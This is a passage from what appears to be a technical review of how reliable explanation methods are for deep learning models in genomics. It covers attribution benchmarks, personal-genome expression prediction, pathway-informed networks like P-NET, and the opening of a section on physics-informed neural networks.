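Several nodes in the network responded to the motif. Some raised the prediction and others lowered it. Their overall effect was to raise it, but the classifier could rely on the nodes that lowered it. Yang and Mahony corrected the sign by removing the correlations between nodes before fitting the classifier. TF-MoDISco's results for the same protein were ambiguous, with its motif listed as both the strongest positive and the strongest negative pattern.

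Zhou and colleagues, who mapped the 3,575 genomics papers, also audited explanations of protein-binding predictions. They chose five transcription factors:

- CTCF and MAX, whose clear motifs should be easy to find
- SP1, which binds in regions rich in G and C, and TBP, which binds in regions rich in A and T
- GATA1, whose motif is only about six letters long

The researchers trained three DNA models on about 289,000 sequences and tested them on about 11,500 from chromosome 9, which they had excluded from the training data. They explained the predictions with DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, mutagenesis, LIME and the categorical Jacobian, which measures how changing one position alters a model's predictions at the others.

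The methods agreed poorly. The highest average rank correlation between any two was 0.373, for mutagenesis and LIME, and the correlation between integrated gradients and the Jacobian was −0.021. Agreement on the 20 highest-scoring positions was better than Zhou and colleagues suggest. They divided the number of positions that two lists share by the number that appear in either list. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients scored highest, at 0.494, which means that their lists shared about 13 of 20 positions, although Zhou and colleagues describe this as agreement on fewer than half.

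The test of scientific agreement measured how much of the stretch with the highest total attribution overlapped the known binding site. For one model, the median overlap was above 0.5 for CTCF with every method. It was mostly 0.2 to 0.4 for GATA1 and MAX, although MAX was meant to be easy. For SP1 and TBP, most overlaps were close to zero.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that base composition, the mix of letters in a region, confounded the explanations for SP1 and TBP. If a model relies on that mix, a faithful explanation spreads importance across the region and misses the binding site. In their deletion test, masking the top-ranked letters barely lowered the predictions for these two proteins, which fits this account. Yang and Mahony also found signs that their networks used GC-rich stretches to predict binding.

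The shortage of known binding sites may also matter. Only 5% of the TBP sequences and 11% of the SP1 sequences have an annotated site, compared with 41% for CTCF. These percentages include unbound sequences, but the TBP and SP1 models probably had fewer examples of the motif to learn from, which would make them more likely to rely on other features.

None of this is evidence about distribution shift. The chromosome 9 sequences were new to the models, but they came from the same human genome and the same kind of experiment as the training data. The poor scores for SP1 and TBP came from separate prediction tasks, not from testing one model on unfamiliar data. Some of the explained sequences may not have been new to the models, because the 88,818 annotated sequences that Zhou and colleagues count for the motif test include training data.

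### Planted variants in the UK Biobank

Researchers can test explanations more directly by planting signals in real data. Reynolds and Pan (2025) did this in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, with networks that predict height from more than half a million genetic variants. The data came from about 300,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. The networks' input was a list of each person's variants instead of a DNA sequence.

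They added 400 artificial variants, 100 of each of four types. The effect of an additive variant grows with each copy a person carries. A dominant variant has its full effect with one copy, and a recessive variant needs two. The effect of an epistatic variant depends on another variant. Recall is the share of artificial variants that an explanation ranks in the top 1%, so a random ranking would score about 0.01.

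In a separate test of precision, Reynolds and Pan gave a network as many decoys as real variants, making the decoys by shuffling real variants between people. They defined precision as one minus the ratio of decoys to real variants in the top-scoring 1%. To measure stability, they trained ten networks and divided the standard deviation of each variant's score across the networks by its average score.

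| Method | Additive recall | Dominant recall | Recessive recall | Epistatic recall | Precision | Median variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Linear association test | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – |

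DeepLIFT and a gradient-based version of SHAP scored almost the same as integrated gradients. Smoothing averages the explanations of many slightly noisy copies of the input. At a precision of 0.92, about 900 of the top 11,703 variants are decoys, and at 0.77, about 2,200 are.

A faithful explanation can still have low recall if the network never learned to use a variant. But smoothing raised the recall of integrated gradients for dominant variants from 0.39 to 0.99 without changing the network, so the method must have caused much of the low recall. This is probably because Reynolds and Pan used the most common genotype as the baseline. Integrated gradients multiply by the difference between input and baseline, so anyone with the common genotype contributes a score of zero. Only 10 to 14% of people carried a planted dominant variant, so most people contributed zero until smoothing added noise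 that moved their inputs off the baseline.

This could also mislead someone comparing populations. Suppose the network's gradient for a variant is always 1. If 12% of people carry one copy and the rest carry none, the average score is 0.12. In a population where 40% carry one copy and the rest carry none, it is 0.40, even though the network uses the variant in the same way.

The planted variants were also easier to find than real causes. Reynolds and Pan generated them from the participants' recorded heights, so the variants predicted height without causing it, and they lacked the correlations that real variants have with their neighbours. The training and test participants came from the same group of people, who all identified as white British, so the benchmark measures reliability on familiar data. The participants whom Reynolds and Pan excluded would be a natural group for testing reliability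 on unfamiliar data, because the same procedure could generate planted variants for them.

### Personal genomes and the direction of an effect

Most sequence-to-function models learn from a single reference genome. Their developers hope the models will also explain differences between people, whose DNA differs from the reference at scattered positions.

Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression from DNA*, tested this with the genomes of 839 people and measurements of gene expression in their brains. Across 13,397 genes, Enformer's predictions from reference DNA had a correlation of 0.58 with each gene's average expression. The team then gave Enformer each person's own DNA and tested, gene by gene, how well it predicted which people expressed the gene more. The average correlation across 6,825 genes was 0.01.

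Enformer did much better than the average on some genes and much worse on others. For *DDX11*, the correlation was 0.85, and mutagenesis picked out the same variant that a separate statistical analysis had identified as the cause. For *GSTM3*, it was −0.49, so people whom Enformer predicted to have high expression tended to have low expression. Predictions were significantly related to expression for 598 genes, and the relation was negative for 195 of these (33%).

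The result was worse for genes with a known causal variant. Among 184 such genes, 80 (43%) had a negative correlation. A coin toss for each gene would produce a split at least this uneven about 9% of the time, so the directions Enformer predicted for these genes were hard to distinguish from chance.

Sasse and colleagues used attributions to find the source of the errors. If $g_{ij}$ is the number of copies of variant $j$ that person $i$ carries and $w_j$ is the variant's attribution, then Enformer's prediction for a gene is roughly

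$$\hat y_i \approx c + \sum_j w_j\, g_{ij}$$

where $c$ is a constant. This approximation was reasonable for 95% of the genes they examined, which is good evidence that the attributions were faithful. In 85% of 256 genes, five or fewer variants drove the differences between people. The team compared the sign of each driver's attribution with the direction of its statistical association with expression. Where Enformer's predictions ran the wrong way, the drivers almost always had the wrong sign.

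Arithmetic partly guarantees that match. If a gene has one driver, the prediction is $c + w g_i$. The prediction's correlation with expression then has the same sign as the variant's own association with expression if $w$ is positive, and the opposite sign if $w$ is negative. So when predictions correlate negatively with expression, the driver's attribution must have the wrong sign, at least if both comparisons use the same people. The analysis shows where the error lies but doesn't independently confirm it.

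The statistical associations are also an imperfect standard, because people inherit neighbouring variants together. A variant can be associated with high expression only because it usually accompanies another variant that causes the high expression. Sasse and colleagues argue that a mismatch between Enformer and the associations still strongly suggests that Enformer is wrong.

They also found that most of the driver variants weren't in a coherent high-scoring stretch, where one would expect them to be if the model had recognised a motif. This is a reason to be cautious about reading attributions as binding sites.

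Huang, Shuai and colleagues (2023), in *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*, tested Enformer and three other models on 421 people and 3,259 genes and found the same weakness. Predicted and measured expression had average correlations of 0.32 to 0.55 across genes, but correlations across people centred near zero. The strength of a gene's correlation across people was more consistent between models than its sign. For the gene *SNHG5*, three models had strongly negative correlations and the fourth had a positive one. Huang and colleagues infer that the models often detect that a variant affects expression without correctly predicting whether expression rises or falls. Even a large mutagenesis score from one such model is therefore weak evidence about the direction of a variant's effect.

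### Is a personal genome really unfamiliar?

A person's DNA around a gene is almost identical to the reference genome, but the comparison the model has to make is unfamiliar. During training, it learns to distinguish between genes, whose sequences differ almost everywhere. To explain differences between people, it has to distinguish between copies of one gene that differ at a few letters. Sasse and colleagues suggest that different mechanisms may matter in the two cases, with DNA close to the gene more important for differences between genes and distant DNA more important for differences between people.

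Zhang, Tasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Disease relevance and replicability of deep learning gene expression prediction*, attribute most of the models' good accuracy across genes to predicting whether a gene is on or off. A model could do this well while capturing little about the effects of single-letter changes in DNA.

A reference genome has only one letter at each position, so it contains no differences between people from which to compute a baseline score on familiar sequences. The personal-genome tests therefore don't measure whether attributions got worse. The wrong signs may have been there all along and only been discovered when the models were tested on personal genomes.

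People's DNA contains enough information to get the direction right for many genes. Sasse and colleagues also tested PrediXcan, a set of linear models trained on differences between people. PrediXcan significantly predicted 921 of 1,570 genes, all in the right direction, while Enformer significantly predicted 162.

### Training on many people's genomes

Two teams have since retrained Enformer on the genomes of hundreds of people, and both improved its predictions for the genes they trained on. In *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes*, Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026) compared the signs of variant scores from their version, Variformer, with those from a linear model trained on the same people. For variants with sizeable weights, the signs matched 97.4% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the original Enformer.

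This is a large improvement in scientific agreement, but the figures come from 42 of 301 genes, chosen because Variformer predicted them well. The linear model can also give weight to a variant that merely occurs alongside the cause, so agreement on the sign doesn't prove that either model found the cause.

Rastogi, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data*, trained Enformer on pairs of people. If $z_i$ is person $i$'s expression of a gene, relative to other people's, and $\hat z_i$ is the prediction, training minimises

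$$\big[(z_i - z_j) - (\hat z_i - \hat z_j)\big]^2$$

so the model has to attribute the difference between two people to the few letters where their DNA differs. The team then tested it on three groups of genes:

- For 200 genes, they trained on some people and tested on others from the same mix of populations. The average correlation was 0.28, up from 0.06 for the original Enformer.
- For another 200, they trained on people of European ancestry and tested on Yoruba people from Nigeria. The average was 0.17.
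- For 670 genes that they had left out of the retraining, the new model did no better than the original, or slightly worse.

The lower score for Yoruba people measures predictions and comes from a different set of genes. Rastogi and colleagues found that variants missing from the training data accounted for only part of the drop, which they attribute mainly to the model's failure to identify causal variants. If they are right, the explanations were already wrong for Europeans. As with genes A and B in the earlier example, the model may rely on a non-causal variant that accompanies the causal one only in Europeans. Its predictions then get worse for Yoruba people, but an explanation that highlights this variant is wrong about the biology in both groups.

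Retraining did improve the ranking of variants for familiar genes. Rastogi and colleagues used a separate, globally diverse study to classify variants as probably causal or probably not, and the retrained model distinguished the two groups best. Even the original Enformer did better than several linear models, which supports the view that it identifies important variants more reliably than it predicts the direction of their effects. However, the test included only variants that were in the training data of all the retrained and linear models.

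The failure on new genes is more serious for explaining unfamiliar DNA. Drusinsky and colleagues found it too, and increasing the number of training genes from about 300 to 11,000 didn't help. Both teams report it as a failure of prediction, but it probably extends to the explanations. Rastogi and colleagues describe their retrained model as largely additive, so its predictions follow from its variant scores much as in the formula above. Its predictions for many of the new genes were in the wrong direction, which implies that the scores of important variants had the wrong sign. A researcher who checked the model's explanations only on genes used in retraining would overestimate their reliability.

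### Structural variants and other species

Huang and colleagues included only single-letter variants in their personal sequences, as did Drusinsky and colleagues. Their results therefore don't cover structural variants, which are larger changes that insert, delete, copy or reverse whole stretches of DNA.

Zhan and Wu, who reviewed models of plant DNA, recommend testing models on such variants because they are common in crops. Many of these variants come from transposable elements, sequences that can copy or move themselves around the genome. An insertion can add a binding site or push an existing one further from its gene.

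Structural variants also make attributions harder to compare. If an insertion moves a binding site from position 500 to position 800, a position-by-position comparison of the two attribution maps will show a large difference, even if the model uses the site in the same way. Researchers would first have to align the two sequences, and the inserted letters would still have no counterpart in the original. They would also need to run the model with and without the whole insertion, because mutating single letters doesn't capture its combined effect.

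DNA from another species has many such changes and a different overall mix of letters, which matters for models that rely on GC content. Zhan and Wu list related ways attributions can fail, such as highlighting letters beside the true binding site or responding to repetitive DNA, but they don't measure how often either happens. They also cite work on four plants in which models' predictions transferred better between sorghum and maize than between more distant species.

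In *Performance and Limitations of Out‐Of‐Distribution Detection for Insect DNA Barcoding*, Fujisawa and Imai (2026) seem at first to offer a direct test on new species. They trained networks to identify insects from 20 genera using a short stretch of DNA, and held out the rarer species as unknowns. For known species, they used GradCAM to find the regions that influenced the network's choice of species. The GradCAM scores correlated with the amount of genetic variation in each region, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.76. For unknown species, the corresponding correlations were 0.06 to 0.45.

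But Fujisawa and Imai computed the scores for unknown species from a different output, the network's energy score, which reflects the overall size of its raw outputs and is used to detect species missing from the training data. A position that is identical in all known species can't help tell them apart, but a different letter there could reveal an unknown species. Low agreement with genetic variation may therefore be correct for this task, so the gap doesn't show that reliability fell. To test that, researchers would have to explain the same output for both known and unknown species.

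### New cell types and designed sequences

A new cell type can cause concept shift, which may change the correct explanation. Zhan and Wu give the example of a plant motif that occurs in the control regions of genes in both leaves and roots. It works mainly during drought or cold, when the proteins that bind it accumulate. An attribution map that highlights the motif under all conditions would be correct for a drought-stressed leaf but misleading for a well-watered one.

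There is some evidence that what models learn about variants can carry over to new cell types. He, Palamuttam and Danko (2025), in *Training deep learning models on personalized genomic sequences improves variant effect prediction*, trained models on measurements matched to each person's own genome. This improved the models' predictions of variant effects, and they retained what they had learned about variants when the team adapted them to cell types not included in their original training. This is encouraging for mutagenesis scores, which are also predictions of variant effects. However, the team trained the models further for the new cell types, so the result doesn't show that an unadapted model's scores would hold for them.

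Designed DNA can be further from the training data than anything found in nature. If a researcher tries thousands of artificial sequences and keeps those with the highest predicted activity, the selection favours sequences whose activity the model greatly overestimates. In silico mutagenesis would correctly show which letters raise the prediction, but those letters might do nothing in a cell.

Zhan and Wu suggest checking such sequences by screening many at once with reporter assays, then editing the DNA of living cells to confirm the effect. To test an attribution this way, researchers would predict what changing the highlighted letters will do, then make the same change in a familiar and an unfamiliar sequence.

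## Are explanations more reliable when biological pathways are built into the network?

Building pathways into a network gives its internal nodes biological names, but there is little evidence that it makes explanations more reliable. A node's importance can change when researchers retrain the network on the same data, and it depends partly on the node's position in the network rather than on the patient data. Networks with randomly assigned pathways usually predict about as well as networks with real ones. The best evidence for built-in biology comes from a simulation in which the researchers knew the true biology. Almost all of this work uses data similar to the training data, and direct tests of pathway rankings under distribution shift are hard to find.

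### From a pathway database to a network

P-NET's mask comes from Reactome, a curated database that lists which genes belong to which pathways and which pathways are parts of larger ones. Suppose pathway 1 contains genes 1 and 2, and pathway 2 contains genes 2, 3 and 4. The mask then keeps five of the eight possible connections. In the notation used earlier for P-NET's layers, the outputs of the two pathway nodes are

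$$h_1 = f(W_{11}x_1 + W_{21}x_2 + b_1), \qquad h_2 = f(W_{22}x_2 + W_{32}x_3 + W_{42}x_4 + b_2)$$

Gene 1 can now affect the prediction only through $h_1$, so a researcher can name that node after pathway 1 and rank it against the other nodes. Gene 2 belongs to both pathways, so its signal can pass through either.

P-NET has 9,229 gene nodes and 3,073 pathway nodes in six layers. Each gene node has three inputs, which record whether the gene is mutated, amplified (present in extra copies) or deleted.

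Selby and colleagues describe this design as a trade-off. A masked network can represent fewer functions than a fully connected one, but it should generalise better to the biological system it was built for. That benefit depends on the database describing the system accurately. The mask also restricts only which genes feed into a node, not what the node computes from them. A node named "DNA repair" might just count mutations in the repair genes, which could be a rough measure of the tumour's total mutations.

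### Retraining P-NET

Few developers of these networks have checked whether the explanations are stable. In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny looked at 25 models. Only one model had been trained repeatedly, and only one other had been checked by comparing its explanations with those of networks trained on shuffled labels.

Researchers retrained P-NET 50 times on the same tumours, changing only the random seeds that set the starting weights. The new networks predicted about as well as the published one. Many nodes kept similar importance scores, but a significant number scored differently in the published network than in the new ones. In each of the last two layers, the node that ranked first in the published network ranked second in the new ones.

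A drop from first to second place is mild. Importance scores were much less stable in DTox, a pathway network that predicts whether chemical compounds are toxic. Correlations between the scores of pairs of retrained DTox networks ranged from 0.98 to −0.98. These are extremes, not typical values, but a correlation of −0.98 means that two networks trained on the same compounds had almost opposite patterns of node importance.

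*The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks* (Caranzano, Sanavia and colleagues, 2026) disputes the assumption that a network's pathway weights and node activity reflect biological mechanisms, because many different internal settings can produce the same predictions.

Two small examples show how. For the function $\tanh$, which keeps values between −1 and 1,

$$v\tanh(wx) = (-v)\tanh(-wx)$$

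so one network can have high activity in a node exactly where another has low activity, and both make the same prediction. A researcher who reads high activity as "this pathway is switched on" would draw opposite conclusions from the two networks. DeepLIFT scores avoid this particular problem, because the two sign changes cancel.

Networks with built-in pathways can still give different explanations for the same prediction. If two pathways contain the same genes and their nodes have the same activity $h$, their joint contribution is $v_1h + v_2h = (v_1+v_2)h$. Weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or a half each all give the same prediction, but the credit goes to the first pathway, the second, or both.

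Esser-Skala and Fortelny recommend averaging the scores of many retrained networks. In this example, the average would give each pathway about half the credit. That is more stable than a single network's scores, but a biologist still couldn't use it to determine which of the two pathways matters.

### Importance that comes from the network's shape

Averaging also can't remove a bias shared by every network. Pathway nodes that have far more connections than others can gain importance from this alone. Suppose every connection has a weight of 0.1 and every gene has the value 1 in advanced tumours and 0 in the rest. In an advanced tumour, a node with three genes receives 0.3, and one with 30 genes receives 3. After $\tanh$, their outputs are 0.29 and almost 1, so the larger node responds more strongly even though its genes are no more informative.

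Esser-Skala and Fortelny measured this bias in P-NET with two kinds of control. In the first, they replaced the patients' data with artificial data in which every gene was mutated and amplified in every metastatic sample, and no gene was altered in the others. Every gene predicted the outcome perfectly, so none should have been scored as more important than another. The nodes' importance scores still differed clearly, and the differences recurred across the retrained networks. The top nodes scored much higher with real data than with this control, but many lower-ranked nodes did not.

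For the second control, they kept the patients' data but shuffled the labels, leaving no real pattern to learn. The networks predicted new samples no better than chance, but their importance scores were still reproducible and about as large as those from the real labels. These scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the real-label scores, compared with 0.25 for the artificial data. P-NET can therefore produce a stable ranking of its nodes even when it has learned nothing about cancer.

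P-NET's developers had reduced the scores of nodes with unusually many direct connections. Esser-Skala and Fortelny found that this wasn't enough, because the scores followed a node's place in the whole network more closely than its number of direct connections. Nodes scored higher if more of the network fed into them, directly or indirectly, and if more of the shortest paths ran through them.

Their correction puts the scores from real and shuffled labels on a common scale, averages each over the retrained networks, and subtracts:

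$$D_i = \bar C_i^{\,\text{real}} - \bar C_i^{\,\text{shuffled}}$$

*AR* and *MDM4* kept positive scores. *TP53*, a well-known cancer gene, got a negative one, which Esser-Skala and Fortelny attribute to the network's biases.

P-NET gives *TP53* no more importance than it would have with meaningless labels, but this doesn't show that the gene is unimportant in prostate cancer. The shape of the network may not be the only reason for the result. *TP53* is one of the most frequently mutated genes in cancer, so it varies between patients more than most genes do, which gives a network more to fit even when the labels are random. Shuffling the labels preserves this variation, whereas the artificial data remove it. Subtracting the shuffled scores may therefore penalise both frequently mutated genes and well-connected nodes.

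To test the correction, Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained separate networks to recognise metastatic disease in four cancers, using a collection with 1,668 lung, 1,337 breast, 1,007 colorectal and 717 prostate samples. The correction lowered the correlations between importance scores for different cancers from a range of 0.55 to 0.83 to a range of −0.02 to 0.47. They conclude that the corrected scores are more specific to each cancer.

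That is plausible, but there are two other possible explanations for the lower correlations. Subtracting one noisy score from another adds noise, and the correction may remove biology that the cancers share. Splitting the patients with one cancer into two groups would help distinguish these explanations. If the corrected scores agreed well between the two groups, noise would be an unlikely explanation for the low agreement between cancers.

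Each cancer in the four-cancer experiment had its own trained networks, so the experiment doesn't measure whether explanations become less reliable under shift. It does show that similar rankings in two cohorts aren't enough to establish that explanations remain reliable under shift, because the similarity may come mainly from using the same network structure for both.

### Replacing real pathways with random ones

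If the biology in the mask is important, random pathways should make a network worse. Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, tested this with 15 published models, including P-NET. In the networks with masked connections, they gave each pathway a random set of genes but kept its size:

$$\sum_i M'_{ij} = \sum_i M_{ij} \quad \text{for every pathway } j$$

where $M_{ij}$ is 1 if the original mask connects gene $i$ to pathway $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $M'$ is the randomised mask. For models that arrange the data as graphs or images, they randomised the input structure in a similar way. They ran each version 20 times, with a new random split of the samples into 80% for training and 20% for testing.

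The table shows six of the models. AUC measures how well a model ranks one class above the other, and the C-index does the same for survival times. For both, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. $R^2$ is the share of variation that a model predicts.

| Model | Task | Score | Real pathways | Random pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | Primary or metastatic prostate cancer | AUC | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 |
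| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| PASNet | Long or short survival | AUC | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| PathDNN | Drug sensitivity | $R^2$ | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| DeepKEGG | Cancer recurrence | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| MPVNN | Cancer survival | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |

P-NET has a range because the team randomised the links from genes to pathways, the links between pathways, or both. Random pathways did significantly better in PathDNN, DeepKEGG and MPVNN, and the other 12 models showed no significant difference. The averages combine varied results. In MPVNN, for example, real pathways did better on liver cancer (0.710 against 0.598), but random ones did better on colorectal cancer (0.746 against 0.651).

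Caranzano and colleagues suggest that pathway networks benefit from having few connections, whatever those connections represent. They also varied the share of missing connections from 60% to 99% in five models, and the share set by the pathway database was never significantly better than the best alternative. However, *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data* (Kontolati, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Pedersen and colleagues in which randomising the connections clearly reduced performance.

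The comparison of explanations covered four models and ranked their input features, not their pathways. Known tumour-related genes made up 21 of DeepKEGG's 100 top-ranked features when the model used real pathways and 20 when it used random ones. The rank correlation between features in the real and random versions was 0.4 for PASNet and 0.56 for BINN, which classifies patients by the proteins in their samples. Caranzano and colleagues conclude that models with randomised pathways can still find relevant biomarkers.

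This evidence is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. The 21 and 20 DeepKEGG features may not be the same ones, and we would need to know how many tumour-related genes a random list of 100 would contain. The correlations also need a baseline from retraining PASNet with the real pathways. Randomising the pathways changed very little if two such networks have a correlation of only 0.45, but a great deal if they have a correlation of 0.95.

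Even so, the accuracy results undermine a common reason for trusting pathway rankings, which is that the network predicts well. Suppose a randomised P-NET ranks the node named "DNA repair" first. That wouldn't show that DNA repair drives metastasis, because the node's genes were chosen at random. The real P-NET is about as accurate, so its accuracy can't justify that conclusion either. A researcher would need evidence about the node itself, for example from training many networks with random gene sets of the same sizes and checking whether "DNA repair" ranks higher with its real genes than with random ones.

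Random pathways might still do worse than real ones on data from outside the training distribution. Caranzano and colleagues split their samples at random, so their training and test data came from the same source. If real pathways help a network ignore features that predict the outcome only in the training hospitals, the advantage would appear only when the network is tested on data from other hospitals.

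### Evidence that built-in biology can help

*Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning* (Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a network can correct errors in the biological knowledge built into it. The team used LEMBAS, a network that predicts how signals from outside a cell change the activity of transcription factors. Its connections represent known interactions between molecules. The team added 100 random false connections to each network and checked whether training shrank their weights.

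They used two data sets from macrophages (a type of immune cell) and one simulated data set, and trained 50 networks on each at three strengths of a penalty on large weights. Their measure, relative residual area (RRA), compares the distributions of weight sizes for the false and the original connections. It amounts roughly to a ratio of averages:

$$\text{RRA} \approx \frac{\text{average } |w| \text{ of false connections}}{\text{average } |w| \text{ of original connections}}$$

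An RRA of 0 means that training removed the false connections completely, and 1 means that it treated them like the rest.

RRA was below 1 in seven of the nine combinations of data set and penalty, and it tended to fall as the penalty grew. It was 1 or higher only with the two weaker penalties on the larger macrophage data set. One of these gave the best predictions for that data set, so a researcher who chose the penalty by predictive accuracy would have chosen a network that didn't prune.

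The two experiments differed in how many connections were false, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that random pathways work as well as real ones. Nordenstorm and colleagues added a few false connections to a network but kept the original ones, so the network could ignore the false connections and use the originals. Caranzano and colleagues randomised whole sets of connections, so their networks had far fewer real ones to use. A network may be able to ignore a few false connections, and also to fit the data well when most of its connections are false.

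Random connections may also be easier to prune than the errors in real databases. A database might wrongly link two genes because they are usually active together, and such a link could help prediction and survive training. RRA also doesn't show whether the network kept the right connections, because training may shrink real ones too. In the simulated data, where the true weights were known, networks with a lower RRA tended to have more accurate weights, but the correlation was only −0.38. Nordenstorm and colleagues call self-pruning a system-level indication rather than direct evidence about individual connections. They didn't test whether explanations change on new data.

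Kontolati and colleagues come closer to testing a distribution shift. They predicted when maize plants flower from about 20,000 DNA variants, using 693 lines from several breeding populations. Their network has a small subnetwork for each of about 1,000 genes, and the mask connects each gene to the variants statistically linked to its expression. The biology in this network therefore comes mostly from the maize data rather than a pathway database.

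The team held out one population at a time. The network still predicted well when the held-out population was one of the main temperate breeding groups. It did worse on sweet corn and tropical maize, where gene regulation differs more, and the team suggests that the network had overfitted to patterns in the larger groups. This tests predictions under distribution shift, but the team did not compare gene rankings between the training populations and the held-out one.

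To rank the genes, they set the output of each gene's subnetwork to one standard deviation above and below its average, and recorded how far the average predicted flowering time moved:

$$\Delta y_j = \tfrac12\big(|\hat y^{+} - \hat y^{0}| + |\hat y^{-} - \hat y^{0}|\big)$$

where $\hat y^0$ is the original average prediction. The 100 top-ranked genes included several with known links to flowering, such as *zcn8* and *zap1*. That is less surprising than it sounds, because the team had already selected genes whose expression helped to predict flowering in the same data. The selection was also particularly sensitive to how they split the data, so a gene might have a node in one network and none in the next.

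Like the variant scores in the UK Biobank example, these scores depend on the population as well as the network. If a gene's subnetwork output varies half as much in tropical maize as in temperate maize, the gene's score could also be half as large in tropical maize.

Their strongest evidence comes from a simulation of how plants grow side branches. Four substances control the process, and the network's mask correctly linked 1,600 genes to them. Although the team never gave this network the true levels of the substances, three of its four nodes learned to track them closely. The absolute correlations were 0.93 for sucrose, 0.88 for auxin and 0.87 for cytokinins. The sign flipped at random between training runs, as the $\tanh$ example suggests it would. The ranking of the four substances also agreed with their true influence in the simulation.

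The node for strigolactones, the fourth substance, had a correlation of only 0.15. Changes in strigolactones hardly affected branching in the simulated plants, so learning them would have done little to improve the network's predictions. A low importance is correct for those plants. But in plants where strigolactones did control branching, the node would still be labelled "strigolactones" while containing almost no information about them. Building in correct pathways can therefore give correct explanations on familiar data without guaranteeing them on unfamiliar data.

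Some of P-NET's developers also tested its explanations with simulations, in *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance* (Miller, Roman and colleagues, 2025). They split real tumours into two random groups and made mutations in one gene more common in the second group. Whenever P-NET distinguished the groups better than chance, it ranked the altered gene first. When mutations in the gene were very rare, at about one in 1,000 samples, P-NET missed even strong effects. A mutation that is rare at the hospitals that supplied the training data but common elsewhere could therefore be missing from the explanations both at those hospitals and elsewhere.

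In a simulation with 10,000 samples, P-NET also missed some signals it could otherwise detect. Some genes differed between the groups only in how they varied together. P-NET recovered 80% of these when there was no simpler signal, but only 60% when other genes differed strongly in their averages. An explanation that leaves out the missed genes may be an incomplete account of the biology even if it is faithful to the network.

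Miller and colleagues then added inherited variants to the tumour data. P-NET's predictions didn't improve, but *BRCA2*, a gene with known inherited risk variants, rose from 388th to 78th in the ranking of 4,854 genes. The researchers see this as a better explanation, and for this gene it does improve scientific agreement. *BRCA2* ranked first in a network given only inherited variants, but P-NET predicted poorly from such data. That ranking is weak evidence, because in the researchers' own simulations gene ranks meant little when predictions were near chance.

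### Pathway rankings in new cohorts

The variation between retrained P-NET networks is a reason to expect explanations to become less reliable under shift, though it doesn't show this directly, because all the networks learned from the same patients. As with genes A and B in the earlier example, two networks may rely on different pathways that rise and fall together in the training hospitals. Where the pathways are no longer linked, the networks will make different predictions, and at least one will depend on the wrong pathway. Differences between retrained networks can therefore show which parts of an explanation the training data doesn't determine.

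A stable ranking isn't a guarantee, though, as the networks trained on shuffled labels showed.

Testing this under a real shift would require comparing a network's pathway rankings between its training cohort and an external one. P-NET's developers did not do this with their two outside cohorts. *Stage-Stratified Explainable Machine Learning Identifies a Reproducible Transcriptomic Classifier* makes a similar comparison for a different kind of model, using the importance of ten genes in two collections of colorectal tumours. For stage III tumours, the rank correlation was 0.94, about the same as if first and second place were swapped, third and fourth were swapped, and so on. This result may not carry over to P-NET, which has thousands of overlapping pathways that can substitute for one another, rather than ten selected genes.

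A similar test of P-NET would need a stricter baseline. Its uncorrected scores correlated at up to 0.83 between different cancers, so a correlation of 0.8 between two groups of prostate tumours would be weak evidence about prostate cancer. Researchers could score the pathways in both groups without retraining, do the same with networks trained on shuffled labels, and measure how much agreement remains after the correction. They would also need the same share of metastatic tumours in each group, because the mix of patients alone can change P-NET's ranking.

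## Do models trained to obey equations keep their internal workings when they extrapolate?

There is too little evidence to say. In one small network trained on an equation, different layers mattered most at later times, but most of that change happened within the time range it was trained on. There is better evidence that networks that recover parts of an equation from data can fit the data closely and still get the equation wrong, especially towards the ends of the data's range.

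### What the training loss constrains

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) takes a place $x$ and a time $t$ as input and outputs a quantity such as the velocity of a fluid there. A common test case is Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow in one dimension:

$$u_t + u\,u_x = \nu\,u_{xx}$$

Here $u(x,t)$ is the velocity, the subscripts mark its rates of change in time and space, and $\nu$ is the viscosity, which smooths out differences in velocity. The residual $R = u_t + u\,u_x - \nu\,u_{xx}$ measures how far the network's output violates the equation at one point. As in the earlier tumour-growth example, training minimises the error on known values plus a weighted sum of squared residuals. Software can calculate the rates of change from the network itself, so the residual can be used at points where nobody has taken measurements.

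A small residual shows that the output nearly satisfies the equation at those points, but not that the network's internal computation follows the equation. An ordinary numerical solver computes each state from the previous one, using the terms of the equation. A PINN maps $x$ and $t$ directly to an answer. The viscosity appears in the training loss, but it isn't an input, and no weight has to represent it. As with the $\tanh$ example in the previous section, many different internal settings give the same output.

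Nor does a small residual during the training times constrain what happens later. Take the equation $u' = -u$ with $u(0)=1$, whose solution is $e^{-t}$. A network trained on times from 0 to 1 could learn something close to

$$u(t) = e^{-t} + \max(0,\,t-1)^3$$

The residual $u' + u$ of this function is exactly zero up to $t=1$. At $t=2$ the residual is 4, and the function's value is 1.14 instead of 0.14.

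Researchers have mostly studied the failures of PINNs through the loss and its gradients. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to PINNs, states that no earlier work had examined what a trained PINN represents in its hidden layers.

### Which layers matter for each physical quantity?

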